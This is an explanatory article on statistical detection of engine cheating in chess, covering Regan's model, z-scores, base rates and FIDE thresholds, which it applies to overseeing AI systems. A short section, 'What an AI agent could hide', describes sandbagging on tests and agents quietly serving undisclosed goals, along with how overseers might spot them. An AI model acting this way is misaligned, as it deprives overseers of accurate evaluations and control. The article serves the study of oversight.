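# Can statistics reveal hidden superhuman optimization in AI behaviour? Evidence from chess, Go and AI testing

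## What engine assistance is, and why its traces are statistical

Engine assistance is the use of a chess or Go engine, a program that evaluates positions and selects moves, in a game that the players must play unaided. In both games, the best engines are now far stronger than any human. In the Los Angeles Times' *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play* (2022), Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international master, said that ordinary code on a smartphone can beat anyone, including Magnus Carlsen, then the top player.

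Officials sometimes find the device a cheater used. *How to Catch a Chess Cheater* (Goldowsky, 2014) lists a Bluetooth receiver in a player's hat in India in 2006 and a phone that a player consulted in the bathroom at the 2011 German championship. But often the player carries no device. Suppose a friend at home runs an engine and sends three of its moves during a forty-move game to a second friend in the hall, who signals them to the player by where he stands. An arbiter who searched the player afterwards would find nothing, and only the game record would be left to examine.

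A player who cheats with an engine can hide the device but not the moves, because the help is useless unless the player makes them on the board. An honest player could have made any one of those moves, so any trace in the record is statistical, an excess of good moves over what this player would have found alone. Overseers of AI systems have begun to face a similar problem when they examine a record of behaviour from a system that may be more competent than they are.

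### Ratings and the quality of moves

An Elo rating is a number for a player's strength, computed from past results against rated opponents. The difference D between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 75%. Regan (2023), in *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, places masters at 2200 to 2400 and most grandmasters below 2600, with only Carlsen above 2800. The engine Stockfish 16 was rated 3544. Taken at face value, its lead of about 700 points over Carlsen means an expected score of 98%.

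Ratings measure results, so to judge the moves themselves, analysts compare them with an engine's. Engines express the value of a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. If the best move leaves a player 50 centipawns ahead and the player chooses one that leaves him 20 ahead, that move has a centipawn loss of 30. The average loss over many moves roughly measures how accurately someone played.

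The move-match rate is a cruder measure: the share of a player's moves that match the engine's first choice, or sometimes any of its first three. Honest players often match the engine, and their rate rises only slowly with skill. In Regan's reference games from 2006 to 2009, players rated about 2200, roughly master level, chose the first move of the engine Rybka 3 48% of the time. Players rated about 2700, among the world's best, did so 56% of the time.

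### The 2006 world championship

Nobody had published baselines like these when the question of engine assistance first arose in top-level chess. In September 2006 Vladimir Kramnik and Veselin Topalov met in Elista, Russia, to reunify the world title, which had had two rival holders since 1993. Kramnik led 3–1 after four games when Topalov's manager, Silvio Danailov, complained about Kramnik's frequent visits to his private bathroom, the only place without audio or video surveillance. The dispute, which became known as "Toiletgate", led the appeals committee to close the private bathrooms. Kramnik then refused to play game five and forfeited it.

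Kramnik returned under protest for game six. On 4 October Danailov issued a press release, reproduced in ChessBase's *Silvio Danailov accuses Kramnik of using Fritz 9* (2006). It listed how often Kramnik's moves after known opening theory matched the first choice of Fritz 9, a commercial engine.

| Game | Moves counted | Matches with Fritz 9 | Claimed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 41 | 63% |
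| 2 | 46 | 40 | 87% |
| 3 | 46 | 40 | 86% |
| 4 | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| 6 | 18 | 14 | 78% |

Danailov put the total at 78%. The chess statistician Jeff Sonas pointed out that Danailov's own numbers add up to 165 of 215, or 76.7%. Danailov's figure for game three was also impossible, because only 28 of the game's moves came after the opening. Regan believed Danailov meant 24 matches out of 28, which would make the total 149 of 197, or 76%.

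What Danailov left out matters more than the slips. As Goldowsky recounts, nobody outside Topalov's team knew how long Fritz had searched each position, in which mode it had run or how many of the moves were forced. Nor did anyone know how often a leading grandmaster's moves normally match the engine's. There was also some evidence against cheating. In game two Kramnik blundered, allowing a quick checkmate that Topalov missed, and The Moscow Times' *Chess Kings in Toilet Standoff* called this odd for someone supposedly getting computer help. The blunder does count against constant help, but hardly against a few consultations per game.

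### Null models and z-scores

Whether 87% is high depends on what an honest player of Kramnik's strength would have scored in the same positions. A null model is a description of honest behaviour precise enough to predict such a score.

Coins give the simplest case. For 100 flips, the null model is a fair coin whose flips do not affect one another. It predicts 50 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 5 (the square root of 100 × ½ × ½). The standard deviation measures the usual spread: about two runs in three give between 45 and 55 heads, and about 19 in 20 give between 40 and 60. A z-score is the distance from the expected result in these units:

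z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

So 60 heads has a z-score of 2, and 70 heads a z-score of 4. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022) lists how often chance alone produces a score at least that high: once in 44 for a z-score of 2, once in 741 for 3, once in 31,574 for 4, and about once in 3.5 million for 5. Regan reports his first screening of tournament players on the same scale as the number of heads, where 50 is the result a player's rating predicts and 5 is the standard deviation.

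Choosing the null model is harder than doing the arithmetic, and game two of the 2006 match shows how much the conclusion depends on that choice. For *Testing Team Topalov's Claims of Cheating at Chess* (2006), Regan ran Fritz 9 himself and logged its preferred move at several search depths. He got a match rate of 85%, close to Danailov's. But he judged 25 of the 46 moves basically forced, meaning that any strong player would have found them. The matches on the other 21 looked random to him.

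If an honest player matches the engine on each of the 46 moves with probability one half, the expected number of matches is 23 and the standard deviation is 3.4. Danailov's 40 matches then have a z-score of 5.0, which makes the game a one-in-3.5-million event. If the 25 forced moves are instead certain matches and only the other 21 have probability one half, the expected number rises to 35.5 and the standard deviation falls to 2.3. The same 40 matches then have a z-score just under 2, or odds of roughly one in 40. This second null model is still rough, partly because it assumes that Regan's count of forced moves is correct, but it is much closer to how chess works.

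Regan's other checks also gave little support to the cheating allegation. Jason Buczyna tested game two with a different engine, Rybka, and found that 30 of Kramnik's last 32 moves matched. But 21 of the 32 were close to forced, and 5 of the other 11 involved ties between moves. In game three, Regan put the chance of reproducing Danailov's figure in any given run at under 2%, and Topalov matched Fritz more often than Kramnik did. Regan preliminarily concluded that there was "no determinative statistical evidence" of cheating, but added that this did not prove its absence. Wenner (2016) writes in *Ken Regan ’81* that Kramnik was later proven innocent, but Regan's tests could not establish that.

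Regan drew a principle from the case and set it out in *Measuring Fidelity to a Computer Agent*. When one move stands out clearly from the rest, a strong human will probably find it, so a match there is weak evidence of engine assistance. A match on a move that the engine rates slightly but surely above many close alternatives is much stronger evidence. Applying this principle requires converting an engine's evaluations into probabilities that an honest player would choose each move. Regan began this work in October 2006 and eventually produced a model that assigns a probability to every legal move according to the player's skill. In January 2011 he still described reliable confidence intervals as "within reach".

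### Base rates

Even a sound null model gives only the probability of the evidence if the player is honest. An official wants the probability that the player is honest given the evidence, and calculating that also requires the base rate, which is the share of players who cheat.

Suppose 10,000 people each flip a coin 100 times, and two of them have trick coins that always give at least 65 heads. A fair coin does so about once in 741 runs, so 13 or 14 honest people will also get that result. Only two of the roughly 15 people with 65 heads or more cheated. If 200 of the 10,000 have trick coins instead, about 13 honest people still get 65 heads or more, but the probability that someone with that result cheated rises to about 94%.

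These are roughly the two situations in chess. Regan estimates that 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000 players cheat in person, and 1 in 50 to 1 in 100 cheat online.

People often skip this step. *Computer move?*, an otherwise careful account of cheating detection by the economic consultancy Oxera, treats a z-score of 4.5 as a 1-in-300,000 probability that the player had no help. That figure is actually how often honest players score that high. Lawyers call this confusion the prosecutor's fallacy, and Polson and Sokolov (2024) find it in an accusation by Kramnik, who questioned Hikaru Nakamura's 45.5 points out of 46 in online blitz because such a streak is improbable. Starting from an assessment by the former world champion Viswanathan Anand, they put the probability that Nakamura did not cheat at 99.6%. A different starting assessment would give a different number, but the probability cannot be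 calculated without one.

### Why a single brilliant move proves nothing

In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played its famous Move 37 against Lee Sedol. Its lead researcher, David Silver, said that AlphaGo's model of human play gave the move a probability of 1 in 10,000. An article in The Conversation rightly notes that the same move from a human would be some evidence of help, but that any human could make it. Improbable moves are also less rare than they sound. Most Go positions allow many legal moves, a large share of them very unlikely, and people play millions of games, so someone who searches those games for a startling move will find one.

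The player who borrows three moves from an engine is also hard to detect from a single game. If he would have matched the engine half the time anyway, the help adds an average of 1.5 matches to the 20 expected over forty moves. The standard deviation is about 3.2, so the help raises his expected count by about half a standard deviation, and an honest player exceeds his own average by at least that much in about one game in three. Over a hundred such games, he would have about 150 extra matches with a standard deviation of 32, which gives a z-score of nearly 5. Evidence accumulates over many moves, but the null model must be accurate enough that its small errors don't accumulate too.

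A single game is not much better evidence of cheating than a single move. *Doing Science Faithfully* (Regan, 2026) discusses a win by Javokhir Sindarov in round five of the 2026 Candidates, the tournament that selects the challenger for the world title. Observers noticed that all his moves matched the choices of the engine Stockfish 18. Regan reproduced this and found the same with another new engine, Reckless, but he had not yet fully calibrated his methods for either. Without a figure for how often an elite player would match these engines in those positions, the agreement does not prove that Sindarov cheated, although many people took it as proof.

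Anand has suggested that a single yes-or-no answer per game about whether a sacrifice works could be worth 150 rating points. Regan told Goldowsky that he finds the estimate reliable and that an isolated move is "almost uncatchable" by his regular methods.

### What an AI agent could hide

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by choosing its own actions, and its overseer is the person or system responsible for judging its behaviour. Hidden optimization means choices that serve an aim, or use an ability, that the agent has not disclosed. Secretly using an engine to cheat at chess is one form of hidden optimization.

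A cheat has hidden strength, and the trace it leaves is play that is too good for his rating. An AI agent would leave a similar trace if it solved problems that its earlier test results indicated were too hard for it.

The reverse of engine assistance is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. A chess player may lose on purpose to keep a low rating and enter a tournament section with weaker opponents, and an AI system may underperform on purpose in a test. Errors that do not fit together, such as failures on easy questions beside successes on hard ones, can reveal sandbagging, as can ability that appears under other conditions. A low score alone is not enough, because weak players and weak systems also score low.

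A hidden aim need not change the level of play. A player who has secretly bet that the game will last more than sixty moves could play good chess and, whenever two moves are about equally strong, pick the one that prolongs the game. His rating, centipawn loss and move-match rate may all look normal. The trace is in his choices between nearly equal moves, and an investigator who has not thought of the bet has little reason to count how often he picks the one that prolongs the game. An AI agent with an undisclosed goal could likewise do its assigned work well and serve the other goal wherever the work leaves it a choice.

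## How a rating-based model predicts a player's errors

A player's move-match rate depends heavily on how many of his moves are forced. In *Prof. Regan's statistical system*, an article for tournament arbiters, Regan (2025) uses 20% as a working figure for how many positions have a forced or otherwise obvious best move. The share can be far higher in a single game, as it was in game two of the 2006 match.

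Skill affects a player's match rate with a chess engine less than most people would guess. Between ratings of 1400 and 2800, the expected match rate with the engine Stockfish 16 rises only from 39% to 61%, or from just under 25% to just over 50% if obvious positions are excluded. With all positions included, 100 rating points add an average of about 1.6 percentage points, or three matches in 200 moves, while chance alone gives a standard deviation of about seven matches. A dozen extra forced positions would also add about seven matches, more than 200 rating points would.

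### Near-perfect games from before computers

Barnes and Hernandez-Castro (2015), in *On the limits of engine analysis for cheating detection in chess*, looked for honest games that a cheating detector would flag. They were highly confident that nobody had cheated in the games they chose, mostly because strong engines did not yet exist. *Automatic detection of cheating* (2015), a chess blogger's summary of the paper, gives the details. The sample had 70,000 games from before 1950 and 50,000 from 1950 to 2005. They used a database of 7 million games to find where each game left known opening moves. They ran Stockfish 3 briefly on every game, searched the most suspicious ones more deeply, and repeated this until 250 remained.

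They used two statistics, which they define on their University of Kent software page, *A UCI-based Chess Game Analyser*. The coincidence value is the share of a player's moves after the opening that the engine rates equal to its own preferred move. The average error is the player's mean centipawn loss over all moves after the opening.

Some of the old games were nearly perfect. In New York in 1889, Max Weiss played 26 consecutive moves that the engine could not improve on, and Paul Morphy played ten in a row in an 1857 game. A modern game that led the grandmaster Shakhriyar Mamedyarov to accuse his opponent, Igor Kurnosov, of cheating would not have stood out, because it was short and Kurnosov played only six perfect moves.

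Barnes and Hernandez-Castro concluded that the moves of a single game are unsafe as evidence of cheating, even as a starting point for a case. They also showed that a game has no definitive match rate. The rate depends on how deeply the engine searches, and it can differ between two runs with identical settings if the engine uses several processor threads, because the threads divide the work differently each time.

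This is good evidence that honest people sometimes play like engines, but weaker evidence of how often they do, because the researchers searched for the most extreme games among 120,000. An analyst can largely work around the lack of a definitive match rate by fixing the engine, depth and settings in advance and measuring honest players in the same way. The bigger weakness of both statistics is that they don't account for how hard each move was to find.

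### From engine values to probabilities

Regan's model estimates that difficulty from the alternative moves. An engine first evaluates every reasonable legal move, not only the best move and the one the player chose. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) ran the engine Rybka 3 on up to 50 moves per position, which took six to eight hours of processor time per game. Apart from these evaluations, the model contains no information about chess, such as where the pieces stand.

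The second step is to calculate the loss of each move, written δ, which is how much worse it is than the best move. The best move has a loss of zero. For the others, the model does not simply subtract one evaluation from the other, because people play less accurately once one side is ahead. Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, found that the average error of players about half a pawn ahead was almost double that of players in nearly equal positions. For players half a pawn behind, it was more than double. They concluded that people perceive differences in value relative to the size of the existing advantage, so the model shrinks losses accordingly:

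δ = ∫ dz / (1 + |z|), from the value of the move to the value of the best move

Here z is an evaluation in pawns. An error that turns an equal position into a one-pawn deficit has a scaled loss of 0.69, while one that reduces a two-pawn lead to one pawn has a scaled loss of 0.41.

The third step brings in the player, whom the model describes with two main numbers:

- Sensitivity, s, governs how well he distinguishes between moves of similar value. A lower s is better.
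- Consistency, c, governs how reliably he avoids moves that are clearly bad. A higher c is better.

The last step combines losses and skill into a probability for each move. If p_1 is the probability of the best move, the probability of move i is

p_i = p_1^exp((δ_i/s)^c)

and the probabilities of all the moves must sum to 1. For the best move, the loss is zero and the exponent is 1. For a worse move the exponent is larger, and since p_1 is less than 1, raising it to a larger power gives a smaller probability. A computer then finds the one value of p_1 that makes the sum equal 1. (Regan, Macieja and Haworth print the formula with a minus sign before the inner term, which would make bad moves likelier than good ones. The sign here follows Regan's other accounts.)

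Suppose a position has three moves, with scaled losses of 0, 0.3 and 1.0 pawns. The table gives the probability that each of three invented players chooses each move.

| Player | s | c | Best move | Loss of 0.3 | Loss of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference player | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.002 |
| Less sensitive | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.030 |
| Less consistent | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.024 |

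The two exponents for the reference player are 5.7 and 23.6. Raising 0.77 to those powers gives 0.23 and 0.002. Lowering his consistency makes the large mistake about twelve times as likely but hardly changes how often he makes the small one.

The same formula handles forced moves. If the position has only two moves and the second has a scaled loss of three pawns, the reference player chooses the best one 98% of the time. If five moves are equally good and the rest are terrible, the player chooses each of the five about 20% of the time.

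Most statistical models of choice make each option's probability a multiple of the top option's probability, but Regan's model makes it a power. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (Regan, 2024) reports that the simpler version, which uses multiples, badly underestimates how often people play the second- and third-best moves, while the version with powers underestimates it only slightly.

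The basic formula describes a player with only two numbers, and it always makes the best move the most likely, or tied for most likely. Real players fall into traps, so Regan added a term for moves that look good in a shallow search and worse in a deeper one. With this term, the model predicts an inferior move in about 15% of positions, and its predictions match the move played 2 to 3 percentage points more often.

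### Linking skill to ratings

To find out which values of s and c go with which rating, Regan and Haworth collected games in which both players had ratings close to the same hundred-point mark. They skipped the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. Then they searched for the s and c that best reproduced the choices at each level. These are some of their results for games from 2006 to 2009:

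| Rating | s | c | Predicted match rate | Actual match rate | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.2% | 56.3% | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 2400 | 0.100 | 0.492 | 52.3% | 51.8% | 0.072 | 0.074 |
| 2200 | 0.120 | 0.478 | 49.4% | 48.3% | 0.089 | 0.092 |
| 2000 | 0.143 | 0.464 | 46.9% | 46.1% | 0.110 | 0.115 |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 44.0% | 42.9% | 0.133 | 0.137 |

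The losses are averages per move, in scaled pawns. Both skill numbers change smoothly with rating, which suggests that they measure something real. The prediction errors are small and mostly favour the accused. For ratings below 2700, the model predicted slightly more matches and slightly smaller losses than honest players had, so an honest player would tend to score a little below expectation.

The current version uses more training data. *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (Regan, 2024) describes the training set as all available in-person games at slow time controls from 2010 to 2019 between players near the same rating, with rating markers every 25 points from 1025 to 2825.

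### From probabilities to a z-score

To test a player, Regan looks up the s and c for the player's rating and uses them to calculate the probability of every possible move in each position the player faced. He compares choosing a move to rolling a 1,000-sided die on which more likely moves take up more faces. An honest player's moves should look like a series of these rolls, one for each position.

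The z-score for matches follows from this picture. Let p be the probability that the player chooses the engine's first move in a given position. Count a match as 1 and a miss as 0. The expected count for that position is p, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is p(1 − p). Expected values always add up, and variances add up if the choices are independent. Over many positions, therefore:

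z = (observed matches − Σp) / √Σp(1 − p)

The symbol Σ means a sum over all positions. A forced move with p = 0.98 adds 0.98 to the expected number of matches but only about 0.02 to the variance. A difficult choice with p = 0.4 adds 0.4 to the expected number and 0.24 to the variance.

Suppose a hypothetical player has 125 matches in 200 moves. If 40 of his positions were forced, with a 98% chance of a match in each, and he had a 40% chance in each of the other 160, the expected number of matches is 103.2. The standard deviation is 6.3, so his z-score is 3.5. If 60 positions were forced and the probabilities stayed the same, the expected number rises to 114.8, the standard deviation falls to 5.9, and the same 125 matches give a z-score of 1.7.

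The total is the same whatever order the matches come in, which critics consider a waste of information.

### The three tests that FIDE names

FIDE, the International Chess Federation, has approved only Regan's method for statistical judgments. Its *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) list three tests, each of which gives its own z-score.

Move-matching counts how often the player chose the engine's first move, as in the calculation above.

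The equal-top-value test also counts moves that the engine rates exactly as good as its first choice. Regan finds more than one optimal move in about 8–10% of positions, and which one the engine lists first can be nearly arbitrary. Even so, Regan and Haworth noticed that players choose the first-listed move more often than the others tied with it. They suggested that the first-listed move may have looked better earlier in the engine's search, and perhaps to the human as well. To allow for this, their version of the model subtracts 0.03 pawns from the values of the other tied moves.

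Average scaled difference compares the player's average loss per move with the loss the model predicts. The predicted loss in one position is the sum of each move's loss multiplied by its probability. For the reference player in the three-move illustration, this is 0.23 × 0.3 + 0.002 × 1.0, or about 0.07 pawns. An unusually low average loss is suspicious even if the match rate is normal. *Automatic detection of cheating* points out that a careful cheat may play the engine's second or third choice in quiet positions. He would then match the engine less often, but his average loss would still be very low.

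The regulations combine the three results into one z-score, which officials compare with a threshold that is higher for in-person chess than for online chess. The three tests are not independent, because every move that matches the engine's first choice also counts in the equal-top-value test and has a loss of zero. A run of such moves therefore raises all three scores.

### Intrinsic Performance Ratings

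Regan also runs the model in reverse. He starts from a player's moves, finds the s and c that fit them best, and converts these into an Intrinsic Performance Rating (IPR), an Elo-like number for the quality of the play.

The conversion needs a common standard, because a player will lose less per move in easy positions than in hard ones. Regan, Macieja and Haworth used a fixed set of positions from the world championship events of 2005 to 2007. They calculated the average loss that a player with the fitted s and c would have in those positions, whatever positions he had actually faced. A straight line then gave the rating:

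IPR = 3571 − 15,413 × expected loss per move

Players rated 2500 had an expected loss of 0.0689 scaled pawns, which converts to an Intrinsic Performance Rating (IPR) of 2509. The constants in this conversion apply only to Rybka 3 at the search depth used, and another engine needs its own.

A tournament in Montreal in 1979 shows what the two skill numbers can capture. Anatoly Karpov, then world champion and famous for his strategic judgment, tied for first place with Mikhail Tal, a former champion famous for his tactics. Regan analysed their games with Stockfish 11:

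| | Rating | s | c | IPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpov | 2705 | 0.0156 | 0.307 | 2625 ± 155 |
| Tal | 2615 | 0.0262 | 0.365 | 2730 ± 185 |

Karpov had better sensitivity and Tal had better consistency, as their reputations would suggest, but the practical differences are small. When two moves have a scaled difference of 0.1 pawns, the basic formula predicts that Karpov would choose the worse one 22% of the time and Tal 24%. When the difference is a full pawn, the figures are 7% for Karpov and 6% for Tal.

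Tal's IPR was 105 points higher than Karpov's, but this is poor evidence that he played better. The error bars put Karpov between 2470 and 2780 and Tal between 2545 and 2915, so the ranges mostly overlap. Eighteen games are too few to separate two of the world's best players. The estimate for all the tournament's players combined is much more precise, at 2575 ± 50, and their average rating of 2621 falls within that range. Regan and his co-authors had earlier estimated 2588 for the same event using Rybka 3, so the choice of engine made little difference.

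A player's IPR from one tournament varies even more than ordinary results do. Regan, Macieja and Haworth calculated IPRs for 31 strong players at the 2011 Canadian Open. One player with a Canadian rating of 2647 had an IPR of 2963, while another rated 2439 had an IPR of 1939. Each figure came from fewer than 300 moves, and Regan and his colleagues treat such differences as ordinary variation. An IPR well above a player's rating in one event is therefore weak evidence of cheating.

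An analyst can also produce an extreme IPR by choosing which moves to count. At the 2024 World Senior Team Championship, Regan looked at players rated between 2000 and 2200. On moves that took them at most ten seconds, their IPR was 3235, far above any human's rating. On moves that took them between 10 and 15 minutes, it was 1235. This is probably because people move quickly when they recognise the right move and think for a long time when they are in trouble. The conversion to a common set of positions clearly doesn't remove this difference in difficulty, although it is meant to. Counting only an honest amateur's fast moves could therefore make it look as if they had used an engine.

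### Screening and the full test

The full model takes hours of computing per game, too long to run on everyone at a large tournament, so Regan starts with a faster screening test. It counts how often a player's moves match the engine's first choice, measures the average loss, and compares both with broad averages for players of the same rating. The test produces the Raw Outlier Index, a score on the coin-flip scale, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. Screening can cover a whole tournament within an hour of the last game.

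Even this simple screening test avoids two common mistakes. First, engines often change their preferred move during a search, and a suspicious opponent may count a match if the player's move was the engine's first choice at any point. Screening runs the engine the same way for everyone and compares the player's move only with the engine's final choice. Second, an opponent may pick out the stretch of a game that looks most like engine play. Screening by default covers every move from the 9th to the 60th.

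A high screening score is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove cheating. The events Regan has in mind produce nearly 100,000 player results a year, so a few scores above 70 will occur by chance. In 2023 his screening gave a score of 75 to a player rated in the 1400s who won only four points out of nine, which would be a strange result for someone using an engine.

When officials request the full test, the most common outcome is a lower score, often in the normal range. This is because screening compares the player with an average mix of positions. The invented player in the 200-move example would get the same score of about 67 on his matches whether 40 or 60 of his positions were forced. The full test calculates the probabilities for the positions he actually faced. If those positions were unusually clear-cut, it predicts more matches, and most of the apparent excess disappears.

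This is a correction rather than leniency, but it also means that the screening score is poor evidence by itself. Regan reports it on a different scale from the full test to discourage officials from treating it as a judgment. He has also resisted making the full test available on demand during tournaments.

### Dependence between moves

The z-score formula adds up variances as if each choice were independent. Regan and Haworth acknowledged that this assumption is unrealistic, because a player's consecutive moves often belong to one plan. A player may match the engine five times in a row after finding the right plan, or miss five times in a row after misunderstanding the position.

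This kind of dependence does not change the expected number of matches, but it makes very high and very low totals more common, so an uncorrected z-score would exaggerate how unusual the player's result is. Regan compares the problem to insuring houses against floods. One storm can flood a hundred neighbouring houses, while houses spaced 10 km apart along a line share only a little risk with their nearest neighbours. He argues that chess moves are like the spaced houses, because the dependence fades quickly within a game and he has already removed the opening moves that different games share.

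He corrects for this by lowering each z-score by 10–15%. In the first version of the 200-move example, this reduces the z-score from 3.5 to about 3.0 or 3.1. An honest player's chance of scoring that high rises from about 1 in 4,000 to between 1 in 650 and 1 in 1,100. The size of the correction comes from experiments on real games, which is more reassuring than a theoretical guess.

### The engine as judge

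The model assumes the engine's evaluations are correct, so when the engine rates a player's move too low, the model counts the move as an error. Regan and Haworth wanted an engine far stronger than the best humans, but they estimated that Rybka 3, at the depth they used, played at a rating of only 2650 to 2700, below the top players they were measuring.

Modern engines have largely solved this problem for chess. New engines still need calibration, since they may agree with human players more or less often than the old ones did. That is why Regan could not draw a conclusion from Sindarov's perfect agreement with two new engines in 2026. The original problem is harder for overseers of AI systems, because they may have no trusted judge stronger than the system they are examining.

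### Ratings that lag behind skill

A wrong rating can do more damage than a wrong evaluation. The model predicts an honest player's moves from his rating, so if he is much better than his rating, his honest play will look like cheating. Children and teenagers often improve faster than their ratings do, and the COVID-19 pandemic widened this gap considerably. In *Pandemic Lag* (2021), Regan described official chess ratings as almost entirely frozen for 15 months. In *Interview with Ken Regan* (Krunic, 2024), he said that some young players had improved by 500 to 1,000 points while their ratings did not change.

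One of them was Velpula Sarayu, an Indian player with an official rating of 1845. *Should These Quantities Be Linear* (2023) gives Regan's estimate of her real strength as 2398. He thought this should dispel the rumours about her results. If he is right, she would be expected to score 96% against someone whose real strength was 1845.

The effect on a cheating test would be large. At the average slope between 1400 and 2800, a rating gap of 553 points adds about 9 percentage points to the expected match rate. Without any cheating, that produces 17 extra matches over 200 moves, or roughly 2.5 standard deviations, and 87 extra matches over 1,000 moves, or about 5.5 standard deviations. More games make the test less reliable here, instead of more reliable as they usually would, because the error from a wrong rating grows in proportion to the number of moves while the standard deviation grows only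 with its square root. Regan warns about this for players with more than 300 online games in half a year.

His solution is to estimate a current rating before running the test. In late 2020 he compared young players' performances with the ratings they had held when official play stopped, and fitted a simple formula. It adds 15 points per month of lag for most teenagers, 20 for players aged 12 and 13, and 25 for younger children. The increases are smaller for ratings above 2000 and for girls aged 12 and over. He was still using nearly the same formula in 2024, when players with adjusted ratings often made up more than half the field at large open tournaments.

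Regan checks the formula against whole tournaments. If the young players as a group perform at their adjusted ratings, the adjustment is about right on average, unless most of them are cheating. He reports that it has remained accurate in this sense. But an adjustment that is right on average can still be wrong for the one player accused of cheating, because two players of the same age and official rating can improve at very different speeds. The formula will underrate a child who improves unusually fast, leaving them open to suspicion. It may also overrate a slow improver by a few hundred points, which would hide cheating that raised their play by that amount.

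### Checking the calibration

A well-calibrated model gives honest players high z-scores only as often as they would occur by chance. Regan tests this with what he calls "Frankenstein players", imaginary competitors whose records he assembles at random from the games in his training data. He has run millions of these trials, mostly with sets of 4, 9 or 16 games, and used them to adjust the model until high scores were no more frequent than expected by chance.

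Regan also borrows a test from medicine, devised by the statistician David Spiegelhalter, that checks whether a forecaster's stated probabilities fit the outcomes. Events with a forecast of 70%, for example, should happen about 70% of the time. When Regan applied the test to his chess model, the relative error was mostly within 5%. He then used the same calculation as an additional test of individual players, reasoning that if a reliable model predicts one player badly, something about that player is unusual. So far this test has been neither stronger nor weaker than his original ones.

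Regan calls a model "safe" if honest players' z-scores follow the bell curve, and "sensitive" if real cheating produces high z-scores. His calibration checks are good evidence that his model is safe, at least for players whose ratings are correct and who have played about as many games as those in the trials. The checks don't measure sensitivity, because the simulated players do not cheat. A safe model could still miss most cheats, and Regan says he has accepted some loss of sensitivity to keep his model robust and easy to explain.

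## From an improbable score to a finding of cheating

Under FIDE's Fair Play Regulations, one of Regan's z-scores creates a presumption of cheating if it is above a set threshold. If FIDE's Fair Play Commission, which investigates cheating, then brings disciplinary proceedings, the player has to show that he is innocent. The current regulations have applied since 18 November 2024, and the FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission still relied on them in July 2026, in *Case no. 12/2025* (2026).

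When the score is the only evidence, the threshold for a finding of cheating is 4.25 for online games and 5.00 for games over the board (in person). If there is other evidence, a score of 2.50 or more can support it. For online play, FIDE also allows a finding of cheating when the statistics alone are insufficient but video, expert opinion or the circumstances also indicate cheating.

FIDE chose the thresholds to meet "comfortable satisfaction", a legal standard of proof from the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which hears appeals from many sports. FIDE takes the standard to mean 99% to 99.9% confidence in chess. It estimates that an honest player reaches 4.25 about once in 100,000 results. After allowing for how common online cheating is, FIDE puts the odds against fair play at about 1,000 to 1.

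### Why the in-person threshold is higher

Suppose officials test a million results, each from a different player. If the games were played in person, where Regan estimates that 1 in 10,000 players cheat, 100 of the players cheated. If the games were online and 1 in 100 players cheat, 10,000 of them cheated. The table gives the percentage of cheats among the players who reach each score, assuming that every cheat reaches it.

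| Score of at least | Honest players who reach it, per million | Cheats among those who reach it, in person | Cheats among those who reach it, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 32 | 76% | 99.7% |
| 4.25 | 11 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 5.00 | 0.3 | 99.7% | 99.997% |

With a threshold of 4, officials at in-person events would accuse 32 honest players along with the 100 cheats, so about a quarter of the accused would be innocent. Online, they would accuse about the same number of honest players along with 10,000 cheats, so only about 0.3% of the accused would be innocent. A score of 5 in person is about as convincing as a score of 4 online.

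These assumptions support FIDE's figures. For a score of 4.25 online, the odds of cheating are about 945 to 1. For a score of 5.00 in person, they are about 350 to 1, or 700 to 1 with Regan's higher estimate that 1 in 5,000 players cheat. All three correspond to a probability of cheating between 99% and 99.9%.

But many cheats will not reach the score, especially if they use the engine for only a few moves. If one in ten does, a million in-person results contain only 10 cheats with a score of 5 or more, and the percentage of cheats among people with such scores falls from 99.7% to 97%. For scores of 4 or more it falls from 76% to 24%, so most people with such a score would be honest. How much officials can trust a high score therefore depends on the test's power (the share of cheats who reach that score), which Regan's calibration checks do not measure.

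The percentages also describe everyone above a threshold, and a player who only just reaches it is less likely to be a cheat than the group as a whole. Honest players with scores above 5 will nearly all be close to 5, while cheats could score far higher. If the 100 in-person cheats had scores spread evenly between 5 and 15, one of them would fall between 5.0 and 5.1, along with an average of 0.12 honest players. A player in that range would have about a 90% chance of being a cheat, well below FIDE's 99%.

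### Errors in the null model

At a score of 5, small errors in the null model matter more than chance. If outdated ratings or some other fault caused one in 100,000 honest players to score that high, instead of one in 3.5 million, the percentage of cheats among in-person players with that score would fall to 91%, even if every cheat reached it.

Regan's trials with "Frankenstein players" would probably not detect this fault. Each such player combines games by many people, so one person's outdated rating affects only part of the record and tends to be offset by errors in other people's ratings. When a real teenager plays 300 points above his rating, the error is the same in every game.

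The reversed burden of proof is a serious matter for an honest player, because he cannot prove that he received no signals during a tournament. His best defence may be to challenge the null model, by showing that his rating was out of date or by playing equally well under close supervision. FIDE does not specify how much evidence of this kind would be enough.

FIDE is stricter with people who complain about an opponent. It treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it is based only on an unsupported assumption that someone is playing better than his rating. Regan's test is also based on play above a player's rating, but it measures how unusual that play is.

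### The look-elsewhere effect

Regan counts nearly 100,000 player results in a year. Even if everyone were honest and the null model were perfect, those results would include about 135 scores above 3, three above 4 and one above 4.25. A score above 5 would occur about once in 35 years.

An honest player chosen in advance has a 1 in 31,574 chance of reaching a z-score of 4, but the chance that at least one honest player somewhere reaches 4 during a year is about 96%. The first figure therefore doesn't apply to a score found by searching through a year of results. Chance outliers become more common as people examine more results, which is called the look-elsewhere effect.

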